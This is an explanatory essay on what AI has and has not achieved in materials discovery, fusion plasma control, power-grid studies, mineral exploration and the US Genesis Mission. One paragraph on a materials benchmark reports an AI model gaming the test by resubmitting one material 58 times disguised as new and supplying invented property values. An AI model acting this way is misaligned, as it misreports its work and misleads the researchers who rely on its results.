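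Robots are already good at repetitive experiments. *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026) describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days to improve a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction. But the robot was improving a mixture for a known purpose, not looking for a compound that nobody has made.

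### Elements Claw, from 2.4 million structures to four superconductors

In July 2026, Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, announced Elements Claw, an AI agent that searches for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026) reported that the agent had screened 2.4 million crystal structures and found four previously unknown superconductors, which laboratory tests confirmed. The screening left about 68,000 candidates, while SuperCon, the standard database, held only about 2,000 superconductors after decades of research.

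*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which only one of the four successful materials came from the 68,000 candidates, so those figures don't represent successive stages of a single screening process.

The agent combines a language model, which plans the work and reads papers, with Elements, a model that Li and colleagues trained on 125 million arrangements of atoms. They started with about 72,000 structures from two databases. A version of Elements estimated the temperature below which each would superconduct, and 1,524 had estimates above 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). The language model then searched the literature for each one, and people checked its work. This identified 158 known superconductors, 385 materials known not to superconduct, and 981 whose status nobody seemed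 to have settled.

Li and colleagues used the settled cases to train a classifier, which directed the search towards metallic compounds rich in zirconium and rhenium. The agent then generated new structures in one such family, containing hafnium, zirconium and rhenium. It kept those that were less than 50 millielectronvolts above the hull and had an estimated transition temperature above 4 kelvin. The researchers made three of them. The agent screened all 2.4 million structures only after these and other experiments. The screening took 28 hours of computing on graphics processors.

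Li and colleagues narrowed 68,000 candidates to one target by first keeping only structures with the rhenium framework that had just worked. This left a few closely related structures, and they made the one with the highest estimate in its family.

| Compound | How the search reached it | Reported transition | Resistance begins to fall, then reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Chosen from the 68,000 | 6.5 K | 6.8 K, 6.0 K |
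| HfZrRe₄ | Generated by the model | 5.9 K | 6.7 K, 6.1 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | Database entry with a corrected structure | 3.5 K | Magnetic measurement only |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Existing database entry | 2.5 K | 3.0 K, 2.0 K |

The researchers checked each material's structure with X-rays and measured its magnetism and, in most cases, its resistance. A superconductor pushes out magnetic fields, so the magnetic test helps to show that the bulk of the sample is superconducting, not just a small impurity. The other two compounds that the model generated also became superconducting, at 5.9 and 5.7 kelvin. A further prediction, Zr₂VRe₃, failed. The researchers made it with the structure they wanted, but only about 0.3% of it behaved like a superconductor. They attribute this to the magnetism of the vanadium atoms, which their training data did not capture.

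The agent was right about six of the seven predicted superconductors whose synthesis the researchers report. This high rate is partly due to the choice of compounds, which look similar to known superconductors. Zr₃ScRe₈ and HfZrRe₄ have two rhenium atoms for every atom of the other metals, as do ZrRe₂ and HfRe₂, superconductors that the agent had already found in the databases. Nearly all the rest of the 68,000 are untested, and the hit rate among them could be much lower.

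None of the four is useful yet. The best superconducts at about 6 kelvin (−267 °C), while niobium-titanium, the standard alloy in hospital scanners, does so at around 9 kelvin and needs no rhenium, one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust. Power grids would benefit most from materials that need much less cooling, such as the copper-oxide superconductors, some of which work in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that standard DFT describes that family badly, so a model trained on DFT data is weakest at finding the materials that would matter most for energy.

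### What became of GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen

Three earlier announcements made materials discovery a standard example of what AI can do for science. Critics have since narrowed the claims made for each.

GNoME came first, in 2023. Google DeepMind used neural networks and DFT to identify 2.2 million crystal structures, and predicted that about 381,000 of them would be stable. The team compared this to nearly 800 years of accumulated knowledge, according to Zhan (2026) in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the candidates and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Some entries have still helped other searches. For example, the GNoME data included Zr₄VRe₇, but with a less stable structure than the one that Elements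 Claw predicted and the laboratory found.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was meant to turn predicted materials into physical samples. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software selected the recipes, robots carried them out, and other software analyzed the X-ray patterns and selected what to try next.

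A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, that none was new. They praised the robotics and objected mainly to how the analysis handled disorder. Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, whereas in a disordered crystal two elements share a set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides crystallise together. DFT databases contain ordered structures, so a computer can list an ordered version of a known disordered material as a new compound. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably such known materials. The software had not detected the disorder, and in some cases it had accepted a poor match between model and measurement.

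In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* after reanalysing the patterns by hand and having reviewers check the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials".

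The correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, and Leeman and colleagues do not, so the two groups can reach different totals from the same powders. The A-Lab did make dozens of compounds with very little human help, which is good evidence for automated synthesis but poor evidence for automated discovery.

MatterGen, which Microsoft published in 2025, can generate crystals with properties that a user chooses, such as stiffness or magnetic strength. Microsoft trained it on roughly 608,000 stable structures. Its developers reported that its structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those from earlier generators. To demonstrate the model, chemists made one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the compound was already in MatterGen's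 training data. Chemists had first made the disordered form in 1971.

Juelsholt's finding means that the one material chosen to show that MatterGen could produce something new failed to show it, for the same reason that most of the A-Lab's materials did. It doesn't prove that everything MatterGen generates is a copy. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes an add-on from MIT that steers such generators towards stable materials, so that researchers spend less time weeding out unusable designs.

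### How often do predicted compounds form?

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tested the databases' predictions on 34 compounds of three elements each. At least one of three large databases had listed each compound as stable or nearly so. The team melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, baked some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and examined the results with X-rays.

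Eight of the 34 formed the predicted crystal or a close variant of it. Chemists had already reported three of those eight, and two more were borderline, leaving three that were new by a strict standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Among the failures, ten formed disordered relatives of the target and eleven separated into several substances. The databases also often disagreed with each other. Of 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

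Arc melting is fast and cheap, but it favours disorder because the samples cool quickly from a high temperature. Some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a slower method. Other tests have given very different results, as Di Gianluca and colleagues show in their review of work by the groups of Gautier, Narayan and Prein.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Compounds made | Of these, new to science |
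|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein's group | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier's group did best by searching a single, well-understood family of compounds and favouring those far below the hull. Its six purest products were at least 130 millielectronvolts per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the Florida successes. The Elements Claw search also succeeded close to known chemistry.

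Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest a way to improve the odds using three checks that need only a computer. Eleven of their 34 targets were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted risk of disorder, and had no predicted vibration that would make the crystal unstable. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. They found this rule by looking back at the same 34 compounds, so it will probably do less well on new ones. They didn't test whether the compounds are useful, and two of the three new compounds they made are mostly platinum.

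### Simulation agents and the missing recipes

Language models have made the computational half of the work easier. In *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026), Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, described a team of AI agents that runs simulations from start to finish. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and an administrator agent divides the work among the other agents. One builds the crystal structure, another finds a suitable formula for the forces between atoms, and others write the input files, send the job to a supercomputer and analyse the output. If the simulation crashes, a reviewer agent reads the error log and helps repair the files.

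Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025) tested the agents on representative elements and alloys in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*. The agents calculated quantities such as the spacing between atoms, the stiffness of the crystal and its melting point, and their results agreed closely with a human expert's. But the expert had to use the starting structure and force formula that the agents had chosen, and Vriza and colleagues say that the choice of formula affects the results more than anything else. The comparison therefore shows that the agents can carry out a simulation correctly, but not whether they choose structures and formulas as well as an expert would.

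This could still matter a great deal to a battery laboratory, because a chemist who has never written a simulation script could run a simulation in a morning. Newer systems go further. *ChatAtom* (2026) turned a single request into a simulation of cracks spreading through copper and aluminium in several phases. All of these results are predictions, though, and faster simulation produces more of them when laboratories already have more than they can test.

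Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* shows how far recipes for making new materials lag behind the search for them. The company asked seven language models to search for materials that conduct heat well but not electricity, which could help to cool stacked computer chips. Each candidate had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and mechanical strength, and be stable against vibration. All seven models succeeded, and together they found more than 500 candidates that were new as far as the company could tell. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run.

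The models also had to write a recipe for making a thin film of each material, and they did this badly. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists, who also reviewed its grading. Discovered Materials breaks down the grades for 510 recipes from four of the models. The grader judged 465 of them too flawed to attempt and 44 worth a try but unlikely to work. It rated one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, as plausible, and Discovered Materials is now trying to make that material. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may write better recipes.

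Some models also gamed the test. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time describing it with a larger repeating block of atoms so that the software would count it as new. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with invented values for heat conduction when the instructions asked for measured ones. The company caught these tricks, but they show why a count of computed discoveries deserves suspicion when the system that finds the materials also supplies the supporting data. Measuring heat conduction in a real sample would expose an invented value.

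### Has AI produced a breakthrough material?

Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on graphene, told an energy forum that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years, but that he had not seen any major breakthrough, Zhan reported in December 2026. He said many people were still busy exploring the next generation of AI models.

A new material usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory into use, and GNoME is only three years old. That would explain why none of the materials has been manufactured, but not why the ones made in the laboratory are so ordinary. Graphene astonished physicists long before it had a market. A superconductor that worked in liquid nitrogen and was easy to make into wire would get the same attention within weeks, but Elements Claw's best result is 6.5 kelvin, far below liquid nitrogen's boiling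 point of 77 kelvin.

The best reply comes from Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *AI能解题不等于推动数学前进* (Zheng, 2026) covers a November 2026 meeting where Yaghi argued that the bottleneck is now choosing among possibilities rather than generating them. Every step towards a commercial material involves many experiments and choices, and researchers mostly make those choices by intuition. They also rarely record the failures that precede a success. He thinks AI could capture that lost knowledge, help people choose based on evidence and greatly shorten development.

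Yaghi's account fits the record well. Elements Claw produced 68,000 candidates, and its makers tested one. The Florida team's simple selection rule would have more than tripled its success rate on the compounds it tried. But although Yaghi explains in his reply why breakthroughs have been scarce and predicts that they will come, he doesn't name one that Novoselov missed.

A Northwestern University professor, whom Zhan also quotes, says that developing an alloy used to take perhaps twenty years and may now take between six months and three years, because AI helps engineers balance strength, corrosion resistance, ease of manufacture and cost. He gives no example, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. The claim is plausible, though, because improving a known kind of material avoids most of the problems described above. Nobody has to prove that the compound is new, and the engineers already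 know how to make something close to it.

Dunia Innovations, a company in Berlin, ran more than 2,500 electrochemical tests on additives for supercapacitors, devices that store electric charge and release it quickly. Khan notes that the company reported a 45% increase in the amount of charge the best mixture could store at a given voltage. This is a measured gain in a property engineers would want, but the company has not shown that it lasts or is worth the price of the additive.

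One widely cited paper cannot be used as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials once they had an AI tool. It also reported more patents and more new products, which is the link between prediction and use that the other studies lack. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Articles written before then, and some written since, still repeat the 44% figure.

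For many energy and resource problems, improving existing materials may matter more than finding new compounds. Jürgen Caro, a chemist in Hannover, points out in Zhan's article that chemists already have more than 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, sponge-like crystals that can trap gases or, in one of Yaghi's projects, pull drinking water out of desert air. Caro wants the existing frameworks to survive moisture and impurities and to be reusable, rather than to have 100,000 more. He expects AI to help with that while scientists do the testing.

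## What can AI do for fusion, power grids and mineral supply?

Fusion power needs better materials too, but most AI work on fusion so far has been about running the machines. A fusion reactor would join nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and turn the energy this releases into electricity. Nuclei repel each other, so to fuse enough of them a reactor has to heat the fuel into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. The leading machine for holding a plasma is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls.

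### The triple product

A plasma can keep itself hot if fusion heats it at least as fast as heat leaks out. This depends on the plasma's density *n*, temperature *T* and confinement time *τ*, a measure of how slowly heat escapes.

Nuclei fuse in pairs, so doubling the density gives four times as much fusion. At the temperatures a reactor would use, doubling the temperature also gives roughly four times as much. Fusion heating is therefore proportional to *n*²*T*². The heat stored in the plasma is proportional to *nT*, and it leaks out at a rate proportional to *nT*/*τ*. Dividing the heating by the leak leaves the product of all three quantities, which has to exceed a threshold:

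*n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Physicists give the temperature here in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV, or about 174 million degrees, meets the condition if its confinement time is two seconds. If the confinement time were only one second, the plasma would need twice the density at the same temperature.

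Below the threshold, a plasma needs heating from outside. Engineers measure a machine's performance by Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power they supply. So far only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, has passed Q = 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). Q doesn't count the electricity that the lasers or heaters waste, so a power plant needs a Q far above 1.

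In fusion, AI mostly helps with confinement, by keeping the plasma in a shape that holds heat well and by giving warning before it collapses. It cannot supply heating power or make the chamber bigger. At MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak, engineers are adding two more injectors, which heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it. *Heat raised for UK's MAST Upgrade fusion machine* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that this hardware alone is expected to raise the plasma's temperature from 30 million to 60 million degrees.

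### Steering a plasma

A plasma can change shape within thousandths of a second, so operators need a control program to steer it. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network for this on a tokamak called TCV. They had trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The network then directly controlled the real machine's 19 magnetic coils and held the plasma in several shapes. It also kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

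Other laboratories have since done the same. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, list uses of similar methods for magnetic control on DIII-D in the United States and on three Chinese machines. Learned controllers have also regulated other plasma properties in South Korea and Japan.

The latest experiment changes less of the existing control system. Conventional shape control relies on virtual circuits. Each is a set of changes to the coil currents that moves one feature of the plasma, such as its outer edge, and leaves the others almost still. Experts calculate virtual circuits beforehand for a few reference shapes and schedule them by hand, but the circuits work less well as the plasma moves away from those shapes. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control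 via neural network emulators*, recalculated them on MAST Upgrade about every five milliseconds while the plasma was running.

The software uses neural networks as surrogate models to estimate seven features of the plasma's shape from the coil currents and a few other numbers. It changes each current slightly in the model, computes how the shape would respond, and uses those responses to work out which current changes would produce a desired change in shape.

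The results were mixed. One discharge (a single run of the machine), in which the plasma was held in a constant shape, lasted as long as planned. In another, the plasma followed deliberate changes of shape until a protection system for a measuring probe ended the run at 563 milliseconds, apparently for unrelated reasons. A harder test stretched the plasma into a shape that has been hard to hold in MAST Upgrade. The change succeeded, but the system lost control at about 380 milliseconds, which the simulation had not predicted. With all seven features under control at once, the plasma lasted its planned second but strayed from its target shape twice.

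Amorisco and colleagues used the same networks for every discharge without retraining them, which shows that the networks can save the experts work. The team had too little machine time to compare its method with conventional control, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks steer better than the experts' schedules.

This is also a good small example of AI under limits. Karnofsky's tool, which displays a plan and lets a person decide, would not work here because a person cannot review a plan in five milliseconds. The networks therefore act without approval, but they only supply numbers to an existing controller, whose safety limits still apply. Before letting the networks do this, the team ran them in the background and recorded their outputs while the old system did the steering.

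Adishchev and colleagues at the company Next Step Fusion want to save effort earlier, when physicists plan a discharge. Planners normally propose a sequence, retune a controller for it, simulate it and start again if it fails. The team instead trained one controller to handle a family of start-up sequences in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The difficult step is moving the early plasma, which touches the inner wall, into a diverted shape, with a magnetic edge that guides escaping heat and particles to a separate exhaust.

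This depended on the right scoring. Adishchev and colleagues let the worst score dominate, so that an excellent density could not make up for a bad shape. They also added a reward for moving the plasma off the wall, because a controller that left it there could otherwise score well. The controller formed the diverted shape in 86% of 1,024 simulated tests and kept it to the end of the 1.2 seconds in 58%. At the highest currents, it kept the shape in only 28% of tests. They believe that, without extra heating, the real machine could not reach the region where the controller performed worst, but they have not tried the controller on EAST.

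### Predicting disruptions

In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its confinement and releases its heat and current into the machine. Today's tokamaks usually withstand this. ITER, the very large international tokamak under construction in southern France, must keep the disruption rate below 1% at full power, according to *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026).

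Neural networks can predict disruptions very well on the machine that supplied their training data, but do much worse on any other. ITER will begin with no data of its own, and its operators cannot risk causing disruptions just to collect examples. To work around this, Liu and colleagues trained a network on data from EAST and tested it on J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak, without using any real J-TEXT disruptions in training. Over 1,596 discharges, its rate of accurate early warnings was 50%. Adding simulated J-TEXT signals to the training raised the rate to 57%.

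That is still far from what ITER needs. If 10% of a machine's discharges would disrupt without intervention, and operators could save every one for which they had a warning, a 57% warning rate would still leave 4.3% disrupting. To get below 1%, the network would have to catch more than 90% of disruptions, early enough for countermeasures to work. ITER could improve its predictions as it gathers data at low power, where disruptions do less damage, but that data would not include the new causes of disruption that Liu and colleagues expect at full power.

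### What fusion is waiting for

AI might also help design reactors, since surrogates let engineers compare many more designs than full simulations would. But the biggest recent change in tokamak design came from stronger magnets. The pressure a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of the field strength, and fusion power grows with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore give 16 times the fusion power from the same volume.

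CFS built its design around this. Its demonstration machine, SPARC, can reach 12.2 tesla with magnets made from high-temperature superconductors. These superconductors belong to the copper-oxide family, which standard simulations model poorly. IBM physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered that family in 1986 without AI, and CFS tested its first large prototype magnet in 2021.

CFS expects SPARC to pass Q = 1 comfortably, because it designed the machine for a Q above 10. In August 2026 Shankland wrote that the company had tested 13 of the main magnets and would start operating SPARC "in coming months". Workers were still assembling the machine, so the Q figures are predictions. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives the predicted fusion power as 50 to 100 megawatts and reports that the company has raised $4 billion in total. CFS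 also plans a power plant, ARC, which would deliver about 400 megawatts of electricity from the early 2030s. That date depends on SPARC working and on CFS building ARC quickly.

ITER is larger and slower. Its builders have installed seven of the nine modules that form the ring and plan to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). The seventh weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear and took 24 hours to lower into place in late November. The work has sped up, and the sixth module went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Next, twelve robots have to weld the nine sectors of the chamber together without distorting the ring. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) calls this ITER's biggest welding task. Under the schedule that ITER's managers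 presented in 2024, research begins in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments begin in 2039.

Even a perfectly controlled plasma would leave two materials problems. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons, which knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal and gradually weaken it. Tritium is also extremely scarce, so a plant has to make its own by letting those neutrons strike lithium. AI can propose tougher alloys and simulate the damage, but engineers will trust a reactor wall only after exposing samples to enough neutrons, which takes years.

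### Checking a power grid faster

Power spreads over all the available lines, and more of it flows along the paths that impede it less, so grid operators cannot choose its route. A power-flow study calculates how much each line carries, given what every power station produces and every customer uses.

In a simple example, identical lines connect each pair of three towns, A, B and C, and each line can carry 100 megawatts. A power station at A sends 90 megawatts to customers at C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 30 megawatts against 60. If the direct line fails, all 90 megawatts go through B, which is within the 100-megawatt limit of the other two lines.

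A developer now wants to build a 40-megawatt solar farm at B that would also supply C. While every line works, none overloads, and the busiest carries about 73 megawatts. But if the line from A to C fails, the line from B to C has to carry 130 megawatts and overloads.

Engineers look for such problems in a connection study, before a new power station or large customer joins the grid. If they find one, the developer may have to pay for a stronger line or wait for one to be built. A real grid might have 10,000 lines. Testing the loss of each one in every hour of a year would take 87.6 million calculations, and each is harder than the example because engineers must also check that voltages stay within limits. So they usually test only a selection of difficult hours.

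A surrogate model trained on solved cases can estimate power flows almost instantly. GridFM 2.0, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). That is about 11,600 a second. A single processor that needed one second per scenario would take almost 32 years, although utilities can divide such work among many processors. The billion scenarios are a target, and GridFM's accuracy at that speed has yet to be demonstrated.

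With that capacity, planners could test many more combinations of weather, demand and failures. They could also repeat a connection study overnight when a developer's withdrawal changes the results for everyone else in the queue. But average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they could trust the answers, as it was for crystals near the convex hull, because small errors matter most on lines close to their limits. An error of 5 megawatts is harmless when a 100-megawatt line is carrying 73 megawatts, but it could hide an overload when the line is carrying 98.

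Engineers could use a conventional program to recheck every case that the surrogate puts above 90 megawatts. This would catch false alarms and most near misses, but not an overload that the surrogate put at 80 megawatts, so they would also need to test the surrogate on rare failures. Even with a faster study, the utility would still have to build the same line. Faster studies help most where the grid already has room for the new project and paperwork is the main delay.

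### Finding, extracting and recycling minerals

Mineral exploration has an unusually clear test, since drilling shows whether the ore is there. Geologists give a model rock maps, magnetic surveys, soil chemistry and the positions of known deposits, and it scores each part of the map for how likely it is to contain ore. Few deposits are known, and an area with no known deposit may never have been drilled. A model can therefore learn where people have looked as well as where ore forms.

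PROSPECTOR, a program that SRI International built in the 1970s from rules supplied by geologists, produced one of the best-known field results more than forty years ago. It marked likely molybdenum ore in an unexplored part of a prospect at Mount Tolman, in Washington State. Later drilling confirmed the prediction, though the site never became a mine. One success is little evidence of a program's hit rate, because judging the rate requires counting the misses too.

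Companies now use machine learning for the same purpose. The best known is KoBold Metals, based in California. Its main project is Mingomba, a rich copper deposit in Zambia that other companies had found before KoBold bought a stake in 2022. Drilling there can therefore show that AI helps to map a known deposit, but not that AI found one.

A fair trial would drill sites chosen by the model and sites chosen by geologists in the same region, and publish every result. If one in 100 of the geologists' sites held ore, and one in 20 of the model's, a company using the model would need on average 20 attempts per discovery instead of 100. That would be a large saving, but the company would still have to get permits and build the mine.

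Extraction is closer to the materials research of the previous section. Rare-earth elements, which are used in the magnets of wind turbines and electric motors, are so chemically similar that refineries need many stages to separate them. If each stage multiplies the ratio of one element to another by 1.5, going from an equal mixture to a ratio of 1,000 to 1 takes at least 18 stages. With a better chemical that tripled the ratio at each stage, seven would be enough, and the refinery could be much smaller.

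One project in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, will use AI to design molecules that bind rare earths in an electrochemical process. MIT leads a similar project, according to MeriTalk's *DOE announces first 278 Genesis Mission projects*. A third team, led by the University of California, Irvine, will use AI agents to map and manage deep underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. All three teams have announced aims but no measurements.

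Better separation would help recycling too, because old magnets contain the same mixtures. At present, AI is more visible in sorting recyclables, where cameras and neural networks identify objects on a conveyor belt and robot arms or jets of air remove them. AMP, an American manufacturer, has advertised robots that make about 80 picks a minute, roughly twice a person's rate. That is the company's own figure, and a recycler would also want to know how pure the sorted material is and how much the robots miss.

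### The Genesis Mission

Several of these projects belong to the Genesis Mission, the largest public attempt to speed up research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the US Department of Energy leads it. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, which would require steady growth of about 7.2% a year. It centers on a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The platform should eventually design experiments and run some research without step-by-step human direction, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*.

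In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for work on 21 scientific challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects selected, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award.

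In October it added 12 larger projects worth $159 million in total, including the rare-earth and geothermal work. Another is a digital twin of SPARC, a simulated copy that CFS will use to plan and improve the machine's operation. By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions.

The department now calls its technology "Super Intelligence", though it still used the term "AI" when it announced the first projects in July. None of the projects above requires superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A system that designs molecules for separating rare earths, or simulates a power grid, would be above-expert AI at most. The projects are limited by subject, but the department is not following the limited-AI strategy as Aguirre or Suleyman describes it, because the mission is meant to speed up science and the platform is supposed to become more autonomous over time.

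The department's first-year milestones are mostly inputs. Besides the projects, they include $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Having the computer is not evidence that scientists have become more productive. Most of the projects were chosen only between July and October, so it is too early to expect much from them. Even if the mission were on course, a 7% gain after one year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

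Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has set a stricter standard. In an article quoted by AIP, he and a co-author argued that scientists using AI must produce verifiable results and open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny. For GridFM, meeting this standard would mean publishing a sample of its scenarios so that outside engineers could run them through a conventional program. Gil told FedScoop that the mission would show "quite a lot of results this year".

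The mission's effect also depends on where its money comes from. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputes. If the reports are right, any gain from the AI projects would first have to make up for the research that lost funding.

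## How much sooner would new energy technology arrive?

If the Genesis Mission meets its goal of making American science twice as productive, new energy technology still won't arrive in half the time, because research is only part of the work. A new battery material, for example, might need 5 years of discovery and then 10 years of scale-up, demonstration and permitting. If AI made discovery twice as fast, the total would fall from 15 years to 12.5. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would be 10.5 years, and even instant discovery would leave the 10 years of later work.

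### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers call this ceiling Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 worked out how much extra processors could speed up a program when only part of the work can be shared among them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents and gives the formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here *p* is the fraction of the original time that can be accelerated, and *N* is how many times faster that part becomes. Discovery takes a third of the battery material's 15 years, so *p* is 1/3. With *N* = 10, the speedup is 15 divided by 10.5, or about 1.43. The speedup never exceeds 1.5, however large *N* becomes.

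The picture changes if AI also shortens the later stages.

| | Later stages take 10 years | Later stages take 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery takes 5 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Discovery takes 6 months | 10.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Discovery is instant | 10 years | 5 years |

Halving the later stages saves as much time as making discovery instant. AI is also unlikely to shorten all of them equally. Suppose the ten years consist of four years of scale-up, three of demonstration and three of permitting. AI might halve scale-up by simulating the manufacturing process, and cut permitting to one year by drafting applications and answering regulators' questions. But if lenders want to see three years of wear on a working plant, the demonstration still takes three years. With discovery down to six months, the total would be 6.5 years, almost half of it spent on demonstration. These reductions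 are only illustrative, and permitting in particular depends on how quickly officials and neighbours decide, as well as on who writes the paperwork.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a laboratory could use faster discovery to attempt more in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this to a later rule, Gustafson's law. If each candidate has a 10% chance of surviving scale-up, and the chances are independent, a company that tries ten of them has a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If someone paid for all ten scale-ups, the battery would arrive hardly any sooner, but it would be much more likely to arrive at all.

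Discovery also has slow steps. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and theory first, because other fields have to wait for experiments to test their ideas. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, models research as a set of tasks in which doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. People account for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest.

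In his main example, infinitely capable AI can multiply the rate of progress by at most 1/*x*², where *x* is the share of today's research spending on tasks the AI doesn't improve or take over. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, *x* would be 2/3 and research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those machine tasks, because laboratories still need furnaces and microscopes, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

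The gains are much larger if AI also takes over people's tasks. If 90% of those tasks were automated and every machine were infinitely good, Jones's limit would be 225 times. If half of the equipment, measured by spending, stayed as it is now, the limit would fall to about 18 times. Physical experiments therefore matter most once AI has taken over the thinking. The squared term comes from Jones's assumption about how well tasks can substitute for each other. If they couldn't, the limit from improving the machines' third of the work would be 1.5 times, as in Amdahl's law.

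### The Materials Genome Initiative

Governments have already tried to shorten the whole path with better computing. Zhang Zengzhi, secretary general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, says in Zhan's article that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use. In 2011 the United States launched the Materials Genome Initiative, which aimed to cut this time by more than half and halve development costs. A later Chinese programme had the same two goals. Zhang says that more than a decade on, researchers worldwide have still not generally achieved them.

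The Initiative began long before modern AI agents, so this record is weak evidence about what they can do. It is better evidence that speeding up only the search is not enough. In the 15-year example, even instant discovery would save only a third of the time, so a programme that aims to halve development time also has to speed up pilot plants and testing. Zhang still expects AI to shorten development greatly.

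### Weak links

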